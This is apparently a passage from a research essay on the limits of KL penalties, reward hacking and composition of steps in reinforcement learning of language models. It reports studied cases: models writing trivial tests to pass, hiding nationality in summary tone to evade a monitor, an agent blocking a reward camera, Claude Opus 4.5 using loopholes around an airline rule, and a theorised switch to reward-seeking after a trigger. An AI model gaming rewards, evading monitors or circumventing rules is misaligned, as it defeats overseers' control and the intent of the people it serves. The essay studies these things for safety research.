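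A measured divergence is hard to interpret unless we know whether it is a total per answer or an average per token. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with no penalty in which the divergence stayed below 0.3 for 150 steps, and takes this as confirmation that the model did not drift catastrophically. If 0.3 is the total for an answer, the probability of a one-in-a-million output could rise only to about 3%. If it is an average per token, the total divergence from the reference over a 1,000-token answer could be 300 nats.

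The first row of the table points to another weakness. The divergence is an average over the policy's outputs, so an output the policy no longer produces drops out of it. If half of the reference model's plans have the driver phone the customer first, a policy could drop these calls entirely with a divergence of 0.69 nats. The van swap adds five times as much. The penalty therefore discourages adding a new trick more than dropping an existing courtesy. It also measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. A swap that fills a customer's hallway could add exactly as much divergence as one that doesn't.

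Training can also make good answers very unlikely. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the starting model needs at most about six tries to find a best answer. Plain policy-gradient training drives the probability of that answer almost to zero, even as the average reward rises, and the policy takes an enormous number of steps to recover. A KL penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy doesn't prevent this, because it strongly opposes the drop only once the probability is already close to zero. The case is artificial, but Huang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in real training.

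A developer can also seek higher rewards without any training, by sampling n answers from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this best-of-n method satisfies

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 1,000 samples, the limit is 5.9 nats. The true divergence can be much smaller, though researchers had often treated the formula as exact. With only two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, regardless of the number of samples. The formula is nearly exact when every output is very improbable, as with long texts.

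Best-of-n has a second limit that the KL divergence doesn't measure. It can select an output only if that output is among the n samples, so an output's probability can't grow more than n-fold. With 1,000 samples, a one-in-a-million output appears at most 0.1% of the time. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could have the same KL divergence of 5.9 nats but produce that output about 48% of the time, if training raised only that output's probability. Two systems can therefore have the same KL divergence from the reference model and differ by a factor of nearly 500 in how often they produce a particular rare output.

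### How developers use the penalty now

Several published recipes have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) leaves it out because a model that learns to reason at length can move far from its starting point anyway. It also scores answers against known solutions, so there is no reward model to exploit. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the model diverged substantially even with the penalty, and that running a second copy of the model to calculate it was not worth the compute. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the second copy didn't fit in the memory of two GPUs. These reasons concern compute, memory and performance, and none of them shows that moving far from the starting model is harmless.

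The training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also had no KL term, but in the tool-use run, the reward discouraged some kinds of misconduct. A model that caused an unrequested side effect scored zero at best, even if it met every requirement of the task, and one that tried to reach the backend of its environment scored −0.25. Rules like these can be much stricter than a KL penalty about the acts they list, but they don't cover acts that nobody thought to list, whereas a KL penalty penalizes any departure from the reference model.

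Other developers vary the strength of the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported that different subjects benefit from different amounts of KL regularization, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *APO* (2025) found that a model without the penalty learned reasoning tasks faster but did worse on general benchmarks. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in mathematical training. Larger coefficients preserved more of the base model's ability to predict other text but led to considerably worse results in mathematics.

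Some developers keep the penalty but regularly replace the reference with the latest policy. The DeepSeek and ProRL recipes do this, according to Huang and colleagues. After each reset, the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the new reference. In the delivery example with β at 1, one round of training would make swaps only slightly more common. But the factors multiply across rounds, so after eight rounds swaps would appear in about three-quarters of the plans, even though the policy would never have moved far from its current reference.

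Huang and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a policy can reach the best answers in small, well-controlled steps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting also worked better than lowering β in training from human feedback, perhaps because resets keep the policy near outputs that the reward model judges accurately. But a developer who wants to use the penalty as a safety limit no longer has a fixed reference point to measure from.

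Minimizing KL divergence can even move a model away from its base. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training several specialist models with reinforcement learning, then training a single model to minimize its divergence from all of them. This keeps the final model close to specialists that had already moved away from the base. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the divergence from the reference model grew gradually throughout reinforcement learning.

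Most of these recipes come from developers who release their models' weights. Huang and colleagues find little consensus even among the leading open recipes on basic choices such as the training objective. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published the reference model, the coefficient or the total divergence for their leading systems. So outsiders can't tell whether any penalty constrained the models that produced the new mathematics, or how far those models had moved from pretraining.

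### Why an imitator can't rule out what people would never do

Even a strict KL penalty with a fixed reference may fail to keep a capable system close to how trusted people would act. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the reference being only a prediction of what those people would do.

Suppose the company's dispatchers never falsify a delivery record. A model that imitates them is trained on only a limited number of their working days, so it gives falsification a probability of one in 1,000. It is still an excellent imitator, and the divergence of the dispatchers from the model, KL(people ‖ imitator), is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the model has a KL penalty of zero. But its divergence from the dispatchers, KL(policy ‖ people), is infinite, because it sometimes falsifies a record, which they never do. Training an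 imitator makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, but safety depends on KL(policy ‖ people), which can still be large.

To see whether a better imitator would solve this, Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal one. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of how the trusted people behave. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and programs that predict the people well gain weight as data come in. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealized formal model of prediction.

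Suppose we add one rule to a program that has predicted the dispatchers well. Once some event E has happened, such as the depot first handling a million parcels in a day, the new program stops imitating dispatchers, searches for a plan with nearly the highest possible reward, and follows it. The two programs make identical predictions until E, so no earlier data can distinguish them. If the rule takes Δ bits to write, the longer program keeps at least 2^−Δ of the shorter one's weight.

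The same rule can be added to every other program to which the imitator assigns probability. When E finally happens, at least about 2^−Δ of the imitator's probability is therefore on programs that pursue maximum reward. An optimizer can exploit this by behaving like the imitator until E and then switching. The switch adds at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, of KL divergence over the whole remaining life of the system. If Δ were 30, the imitator would assign the switch a probability of about one in a billion, and the optimizer could make it certain while adding about 21 nats.

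Δ has to cover descriptions of the event and the reward, a term for how much reward the plan should reach, and the code for the search, but not the plan itself. An ideal imitator could therefore give a fairly high probability to a long and highly original plan, because short instructions would generate it. A real base model can't run such a search internally, so it would probably give low probability to each unfamiliar step of a clever plan, and the penalties for those steps would add up. The KL penalty may therefore limit present models more tightly than it would limit much better imitators, which is the opposite of what a developer would hope.

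More data from the dispatchers would help very little. Events that have already happened no longer count as unprecedented, but simple unprecedented events keep coming, and the one needed might be as simple as the clock reaching a certain time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

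The event E may be any set of histories, so it can also be something the system itself did. This makes the theorem relevant to familiar prompts, because an ordinary request followed by one unusual step from the model could be enough for E to occur, though that step would also add to the KL penalty.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it or that it would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues base the claim of harm on earlier arguments that pursuing an imperfect reward to its limit usually ends badly, for example because a very capable system might seize control of the process that supplies its reward. The theorem also doesn't show that KL divergence is a particularly bad choice. Under a limit on total variation distance, another common measure, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when the reference is a perfect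 copy of the trusted people.

### The teacher–student experiment

To look for the same weakness in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play the teacher in a written conversation. The base model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the reference for the teacher. Another program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token transcript.

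The researchers tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it was either too weak to restrain a successful strategy or so strong that the policy learned nothing. They then built a network whose total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set limit. They trained three policies with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

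With a limit of 20 nats of KL divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty replies also left room for many more replies, and the teacher learned to fit in still more by using single line breaks instead of double ones. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty exchanges, the base model assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of it trying to produce the same silence and succeeded only some of the time.

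GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teaching above that of the 20-nat policies 89% of the time and above that of the 10-nat policies 85% of the time. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total KL budget the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Halving the average divergence per token did not bring the behavior closer to the base model's.

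A KL budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do what the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policies were further from human teachers than from the base model that imitates those teachers, as the theory predicts. But the researchers didn't measure how often silent teachers appear in the training data.

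The conversation began normally and training produced the strange output, so this is a small example of a new response to a familiar kind of prompt. But it tests only part of the theory, because no unprecedented event occurred and the policy did not search for a clever plan. Silence adds little KL divergence because it is simple and repetitive, whereas the behavior in the theorem is simple because a short program can search for whatever earns the most reward. The experiment also used only a handful of runs, a small trained network on top of a fixed model, and a reward that nobody would want a system to maximize. It shows that 20 nats can be enough to wreck a conversation, but not that a sophisticated plan would fit within the same limit.

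Cohen and colleagues also said that all leading language models of 2024 had a KL penalty toward a predictive base model. Their criticism of the penalty doesn't apply directly to models trained without one, but nothing has replaced the restraint it did provide in those models.

### When the reward has rare, enormous errors

Cohen and colleagues show how the reference can fail, but the reward can fail too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how the reward's errors are distributed. In the paper, the measured reward is U = V + X, where V is what the designers want and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that X exceeds a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

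Suppose the chance that the error in the measured reward exceeds x is 1/x². An output with an error of over a million then has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to the average measured reward. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.00015 nats, because it behaves like the base model the other 99.999% of the time. For the same reason, the true quality of its output hardly changes. Policies that favor even rarer and larger errors can make the average measured reward arbitrarily high while the divergence shrinks toward zero.

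Light-tailed errors can't produce this result. If the chance of an error exceeding x is e^−x, any policy that raises the average error by 10 points needs a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and the true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough raises the true quality to any desired level.

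They then tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the result was ambiguous when the larger model scored random tokens. They also searched for high-scoring sequences but found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by about 0.02.

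So the worst case is probably not happening with reward models of that kind. However, the evidence is about scores, which could look harmless even if the errors were harmful. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error and quality are independent in practice. Training could produce a policy that gets huge rewards at almost no divergence, but they think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing.

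A pass-or-fail reward can't have a heavy tail because it never exceeds 1, so much of the training with verifiable rewards avoids this particular danger. The concern raised by Cohen and colleagues remains, because their theorem already assumes that the total reward lies between 0 and 1.

### Quantilization and asking for help

Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit in 2016, called quantilization, which Cohen and colleagues describe as closely related to KL regularization. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's possible plans by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the reference model produces each plan. If q is one in 1,000, it chooses from the best 0.1% of plans.

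A quantilizer can make a plan at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference model. If the reference model proposes a disastrous plan once in 10 million tries, a quantilizer with q set to 1/1,000 will choose it at most once in 10,000. Its expected harm is also at most 1,000 times the reference model's, and this holds without anyone defining harm in advance. Best-of-n sampling has the same limit, with n in place of 1/q, but a KL budget gives no such guarantee for an individual plan.

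The same cap applies to good plans. A quantilizer with q at one in 1,000 can choose a one-in-a-million proof at most 0.1% of the time. To choose it reliably, the quantilizer would need a q near one in a million, which would weaken the guarantee about harm by a factor of 1,000. The limit also has to apply to complete plans, because if a system quantilized ten successive steps separately, each with a factor of 1,000, the combined factor could reach 10^30.

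Lowering q indefinitely may not even improve the results. Kwa and colleagues studied the equivalent method of keeping only outputs whose measured reward exceeds a threshold. When the errors in measured reward are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to that of the reference model, because most of the outputs kept have large positive errors rather than high quality. When the errors have sufficiently light tails, quality keeps rising.

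The remedy that Cohen and colleagues prefer keeps the KL limit and changes the imitator. Their pessimistic imitator maintains a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The leftover probability goes to asking for help. In the delivery example, three plausible models of a dispatcher might look like this:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
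|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to the customer's door | 70% | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| Hold the parcel at the depot | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Leave it with a neighbor without asking | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask a human dispatcher | – | – | – | 25% |

If the set includes an accurate model of the dispatcher, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the dispatcher would. A KL budget measured from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the dispatcher. The imitator assigns zero probability to anything the dispatcher would never do, and no finite budget allows that probability to rise. The unprecedented event no longer creates a loophole, since the imitator doesn't give weight to a strange possibility just because it can't be ruled out.

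This also fills a gap in Plaut's proposal that systems ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. The pessimistic imitator can respond to an unfamiliar action in a familiar situation, because its plausible models may make similar predictions about the situation but different ones about the action.

Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, so there are no experiments with one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the plausible set, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all of the models might miss the same possibility. People also have to be available to answer the imitator's requests. Earlier work by Cohen and others proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over unlimited time, so requests should become rarer, though there could still be a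 great many early on.

The loss of capability would be greatest for original work. Cohen and colleagues expect their scheme to achieve decent superhuman performance but not the best possible, because avoiding radically inhuman behavior also rules out radically inhuman solutions. The van swap might require one phone call to a dispatcher, who could ask about the customer's hallway. For a project like Claude's work on the zeta function, a number theorist could have to answer questions about hundreds of ideas, most of which lead nowhere.

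## Plans assembled from familiar steps

A plan can be new even when all of its steps are familiar. The van swap is an example, and so is much of Claude's work on the zeta function. Researchers call this composition, which means combining known operations in an arrangement that isn't in any training example.

If a company permits 20 kinds of step, a planner can arrange five different ones in 1,860,480 ways. A careful manager could review all 20 kinds in a morning, but no set of training examples would cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible plans.

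### Experiments on combining skills

Jeremy Howard grants that language models are very good at combining known things. This is hard to test on a commercial model because outsiders don't know which combinations its training text contained. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks in which they control the training data.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of invented people and asked questions that required a model to recall some facts from training and find others in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's new editor, and the model would have to remember who her business partner was and what that partner did for a living.

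One version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from worked answers to about 181,000 of these combined questions. It was right 90% of the time on chains of relations it had seen in training, 76% on new combinations of familiar relations, and only 18% on chains that included a relation absent from the training questions. Cheng and colleagues cite the 18% as a sign of memorization, but the 76% is the better measure of composition, and it is fairly high.

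A second version learned to recall facts and to read them from the prompt, but never practiced doing both in one question. It got only 24% to 35% of the combined questions right, so having both skills did not mean it could combine them. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled its scores, including on chains it had not practiced. Models that lacked one of the two skills gained much less.

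The trained model also stayed well ahead of its starting version when both had 512 attempts per question, unlike in the many cases where the starting model caught up. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created an ability that was absent before, but that is too strong, since a model that fails 512 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.6%.

The number puzzle Countdown allows a more exact test. The player combines given numbers to reach a target, so 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on puzzles with three or four numbers. In one experiment they removed the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D, from training. A 1.5B model still learned to use the missing patterns, starting with the shortest. The base model could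 already write these patterns, but it almost never wrote one that solved the given puzzle. So the patterns were not new relative to the base model's outputs, and training mainly taught the model when to use them.

Some arrangements were harder to learn than others. In A/(B − C/D), a model writing from left to right has to commit to dividing A before writing the complicated part. When the 1.5B model used division patterns of this shape, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 77% when the complicated part came first and 88% when the two sides were equally complex. Park and colleagues found a hint of the same difficulty in a 32B model that writes Lean proofs. After reinforcement learning, 29% of its two-part proofs had the harder part last, compared with 35% of the examples it had learned from. This comparison is rough because they didn't have the model's output from before reinforcement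 learning.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, had a 4B model write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a polygon. They trained it on six complications separately, including gravity, a moving container and several balls at once. After reinforcement learning, the share of programs it got right for new combinations, such as a moving container with gravity, rose from almost zero to 60–70%.

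The same model still scored near zero when the starting conditions produced a qualitatively different motion, such as a ball that bounces straight up and down forever. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the need for a new kind of solution. A fully correct simulator should handle such motion too, so the model may have written programs that worked only for the kinds of motion it had practiced.

A similar experiment in mathematics mostly failed. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model on each skill in a pair separately, then gave it problems that required both. One pair was finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, and the combined problem was to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Reinforcement learning greatly improved many of the separate skills, in one case by nearly 70 percentage points. It usually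 added about six points or less on the combined problems, and nothing on the polynomial one. The best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a closely related one.

*OMEGA* also includes problems for which the practiced method is a poor choice. Accuracy on these usually stayed near zero after training. On one set, about the rank of matrices, accuracy was 70% before training and fell by 30 points, apparently because practice with a familiar method had displaced a better one.

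Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) report the most negative result in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* They trained tiny models of about 45 million parameters from scratch to apply sequences of two string operations. One operation replaced each character according to a fixed table, turning TSKE3 into 4EUOT. The other moved the first character to the end, turning 4EUOT into EUOT4. Models pretrained only on sequences that repeated one operation never got a sequence that mixed the two right, and reinforcement learning on mixed sequences didn't help. When mixed sequences made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, the models got about 75% of them right, and reinforcement learning then added up to 10 points.

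### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is how the steps combine. *RL Grokking Recipe* distinguishes structural composition, which merges parts that each keep working, from strategic composition, which needs a new line of reasoning. Adding gravity to a simulation of a moving container is structural, because a programmer can do it without rethinking either part. Finding the common divisor of two polynomials is strategic, because the solver has to notice that a procedure for whole numbers also works on polynomials, and neither of the practiced skills includes that observation.

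The starting success rate matters too. The tiny models never got a mixed sequence right, so training had nothing to reinforce. Ni and colleagues also prove that the ideal result of such training only reweights the base model's outputs, though this can still change behavior greatly when the KL penalty is weak. Partial credit can sometimes provide the missing signal, and it helped the bouncing-ball team teach a model a family of puzzles that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each.

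General experience with combining familiar steps probably explains some of the remaining difference. The Countdown and biography models practiced many combinations during reinforcement learning, though not the ones in the test. The bouncing-ball model didn't, but its pretraining text must have contained many programs that combine features. The tiny models had never seen one operation follow a different one.

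If models need practice at combining steps, developers can train them on combined problems. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) joined pairs of math problems so that the answer to the first determined a number in the second. With the same number of training problems, this raised a 4B model's average on four sets of ordinary competition problems from 16.6% to 18.8%, and a 30B model's from 15.5% to 30.1%. Moving the 4B model gradually from single problems to chains of three raised its average to 26.3%.

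These results fit Howard's view fairly well for small models, which learned many new combinations but few new methods.

### Whether approval of each step covers the whole plan

There is a good argument that a model that has learned to take only acceptable steps will still apply its values when it combines those steps into a plan nobody has seen. Its values affect each choice of what to do next, so a tendency not to falsify records will matter in any plan that requires a false record. Many serious wrongs need at least one step that is wrong on its own. If so, developers would have to teach good conduct for 20 kinds of step, which is far easier than covering 1.86 million plans.

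The model also has its earlier steps in its context as it writes each new one, so by the last step it can object to the plan as a whole. In several of the experiments above, skills carried over to new combinations, and values might too.

But steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. Suppose the delivery company allows early rounds and lets drivers take a parcel to a pickup point if nobody answers the door. A model rewarded for parcels per hour could send vans to offices at seven in the morning, when nobody is there. The drivers would record failed attempts and drop everything at the pickup point. Each step follows the rules and every record is accurate, but the company is no longer delivering parcels to offices. Similarly, someone can deceive a listener by selecting and ordering true statements so that the listener draws a false conclusion. People can also misuse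 a model by splitting a harmful task into parts that look harmless.

The model could still notice the problem, because both the early visit and the failed attempt are in its context. But it would have to judge "record a failed attempt that this plan arranged", when its training covered only "record a failed attempt". The second biography model had both skills and still failed most questions that needed them together, so judging the effects of a combination may also need its own practice. None of these experiments tested that, and a large model that has read a lot about loopholes may do much better than a small one answering questions about invented people.

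### The airline test

In a 2025 test, a real model combined permitted steps in this way. In the airline part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks from the company Sierra, the model plays a service agent who must follow the airline's rules. One rule forbids changes to basic economy flights. When a customer with such a ticket asks for a change, the test's expected response is a refusal.

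Claude Opus 4.5 often found a way around the rule that basic economy passengers can't change flights. Any passenger could change cabin, and passengers outside basic economy could change flights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes the model's reasoning. The model confirms that it can't modify the ticket, rereads the rule about cabins, and proposes upgrading the customer first and then moving the flights by two days. It notes that this would cost the customer more and calls it "a legitimate path within the policy". The test scored this as a failure. Anthropic called the solution insightful and legitimate, but added that in other contexts a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers didn't want.

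Anthropic was more critical in the model's system card, the technical report released with it, where it described the sequence as a permitted path "to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". It also reported a second loophole, in which the model canceled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. The model seemed to act out of sympathy. When a simulated customer had to travel after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

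Whether the first plan breaks the spirit of the rule depends on how it ends. If the customer keeps the upgrade, the airline has sold a more flexible ticket at the usual price and might not mind. But according to the system card, the model could also downgrade the customer afterward. The customer would then hold a basic economy ticket for different flights, which the airline had ruled out. The rules also permit the downgrade, so checking each step against them would not distinguish the two plans.

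The request was ordinary, and the test's designers had not foreseen the answer. The answer could still be on-distribution relative to human text, because travelers share tricks like this and the training data may have included some. The case is better evidence that the model can combine familiar steps than that it can produce something new. It also shows a conflict between two of the model's tendencies, to help a distressed customer and to stay within the rules. The combination of steps let it do both by reading the rules literally.

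Anthropic then rewrote the rule to make clear that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This is encouraging because the model followed the rule's purpose once it was stated, but someone had to notice the loopholes first. Anthropic advises businesses to write rules precisely, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just a particular method. This works best for outcomes they can foresee.

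Opus 4.5 scored about 70% on the original airline tasks, as did the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% on a corrected version, compared with 77.4% for Sonnet 4.5. The corrections also fixed unrelated errors, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the loopholes.

### Training on approval of individual steps

Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model combinations like the early-morning round without anyone intending it. The visit to a closed office earns no reward itself, but it speeds up later steps, and training gives it credit for that. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by following an undesired strategy with at least two steps that are necessary together but not sufficient separately.

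MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary training, a model learns to choose the step that maximizes

reward now + expected later rewards

With MONA, it maximizes

reward now + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but training reinforces a step for its later benefits only if the overseer expects them. A dispatcher would see no point in visiting a closed office, so training would not reinforce the visit even if it raised parcels per hour.

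Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the task they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes all with the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the task. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Both methods used the same rewards, and models trained with MONA also tried the trick during training, but nothing reinforced it.

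The second setting was a loan decision. The model had to summarize an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with concern. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model was about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

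The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task, but within some range of look-ahead it still finished without blocking the camera.

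Approval has to come from foresight, because the problem returns if approval depends on results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based each summary's approval on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the fixed model through the tone of its summaries.

MONA doesn't help when a single step is enough to cheat. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that lists the expected answer to each test. The model also has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a step is useful when it isn't. MONA only removes the reward for such combinations of steps, so a model may still work one out for other reasons. The airline case may be an example, because the test gave no credit for the loophole and the model used it anyway.

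The method also limits originality. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible for a system trained with MONA to learn AlphaGo's move 37, because experts could not see its value in advance. Go has an exact rule for winning, so this limit would have no benefit there. When the reward is imperfect, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and people can't always tell which. In January 2025, the researchers judged the risks from existing systems too limited to justify this loss of originality and recommended better monitoring first. They expect monitoring to become insufficient as systems improve, because a capable model trained against a monitor may learn to evade it.

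The van swap would probably survive, since a dispatcher can easily see why two vans should meet. A less obvious plan might survive if the model explained each step before the overseer judged it, although this would give the model more chances to mislead. Which plans survive depends largely on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can accurately judge. In the airline test, an overseer who judged each booking change separately might approve the upgrade, the new flights and the downgrade, while one who judged the whole conversation would see all three together.

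## Whether learned values hold when the choice of plans widens

In the airline test, Claude Opus 4.5's ordinary tendency to help customers led it to an outcome that the airline had meant to prevent. The request was familiar and the tendency may not have changed, but the model had more plans to choose from than the rule's writers had considered.

### The same goal with more options

*Context disaster*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes the general problem. Its main example is an AI trained to make people smile. At first the AI can do this only by performing its tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and discovers tickling, so the programmers change its goal to exclude smiles from tickling. Then it reads Wikipedia and realizes that heroin would produce far more of what it counts as happiness. After the programmers blocked one way of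 pursuing a bad goal, the AI moved to another, which Arbital calls the nearest unblocked strategy.

Arbital also gives a semi-formal version. Let V be what people truly value, on a scale where 0 is the result of never running the AI, and let U be the AI's own goal. At time t the AI can find and carry out a narrow set of policies, Π₁. At a later time u it has a wider set, Π₂. Write E for an average over possible outcomes, weighted by the AI's beliefs at that time. Then

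π₁ = the policy in Π₁ with the highest Eₜ[U]

π₂ = the policy in Π₂ with the highest Eᵤ[U]

and the problem occurs when

Eₜ[V | π₁] > 0 but Eᵤ[V | π₂] < 0

In words, the policy that best serves the AI's goal is good for people while the AI has few options, and bad for them once it has more. U is the same in both lines. The full statement adds that the programmers also expect π₁ to turn out well, so nobody is deceiving anyone at time t. In the related case of a "treacherous turn", the AI already expects a bad long-term outcome at time t and behaves well only so that people won't correct it.

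These formulas define the problem and explain why good behavior in tests may be weak evidence, but they don't show that the problem is likely. Arbital compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel, where the balls drawn so far are evidence about later ones only if those come from the same barrel or a similar one. Suppose a delivery company asks its planner every morning for the next day's route. If it upgrades the planner to compare 10,000 routes instead of 100, the answers start to come from a different barrel even though the requests haven't changed.

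### What the pessimistic conclusion requires

A simple model shows the effect of widening the choice of plans alone. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An average plan is worth 0, the same as doing nothing. The highest-scoring of 100 plans will score about 3.5 on average. Value and error contribute equally to the score, so about half of that, 1.8, will be true value and the rest will be error. The highest-scoring of 10,000 plans will score about 5.4 on average and have a true value of about 2.7.

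So the score becomes more misleading as the choice widens, but the chosen plan still gets better. Arbital attributes the misleading scores to Goodhart's Curse, the tendency of a search for high scores to select plans that the score overrates. In this model, the curse's only harm is that the chosen plan turns out worse than its score predicted.

Heavy-tailed errors, which can defeat a KL penalty, can also leave the chosen plan no better than an average one. But if the error is independent of the true value, they can't make it worse than average, because a better plan is always at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one. A disaster therefore also requires the average plan to be disastrous.

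Carlsmith summarizes some pessimists as arguing that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong goal yields a world no better, by human standards, than a random arrangement of matter. He has not seen anyone work this out rigorously. He also points out that the usual justifications would apply to small differences between people's values, although AIs may differ from people much more than people differ from one another.

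The other way to get a bad result is for the error to depend on the true value. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with true value, so the score tends to overrate bad plans. The scores have the same spread as before, but the chosen plan is now worth about −0.9 with 100 plans and −1.4 with 10,000. This doesn't match Arbital's story, because the planner does harm from the start and ordinary testing would reveal it.

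For results to start out good and turn bad as the search widens, the score and the true value have to agree on most plans and conflict at the extremes. Suppose errors are independent again, except that one plan in 10,000 has a score of 10 and a true value of −20. A planner that looks at 100 plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan. One that looks at 10,000 has a 63% chance, and it will choose the exception whenever it finds one.

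| How the score relates to true value | Average true value, best of 100 | Average true value, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal error | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Error strongly opposed to true value | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Independent error, plus one exception in 10,000 | 1.6 | −11.6 |

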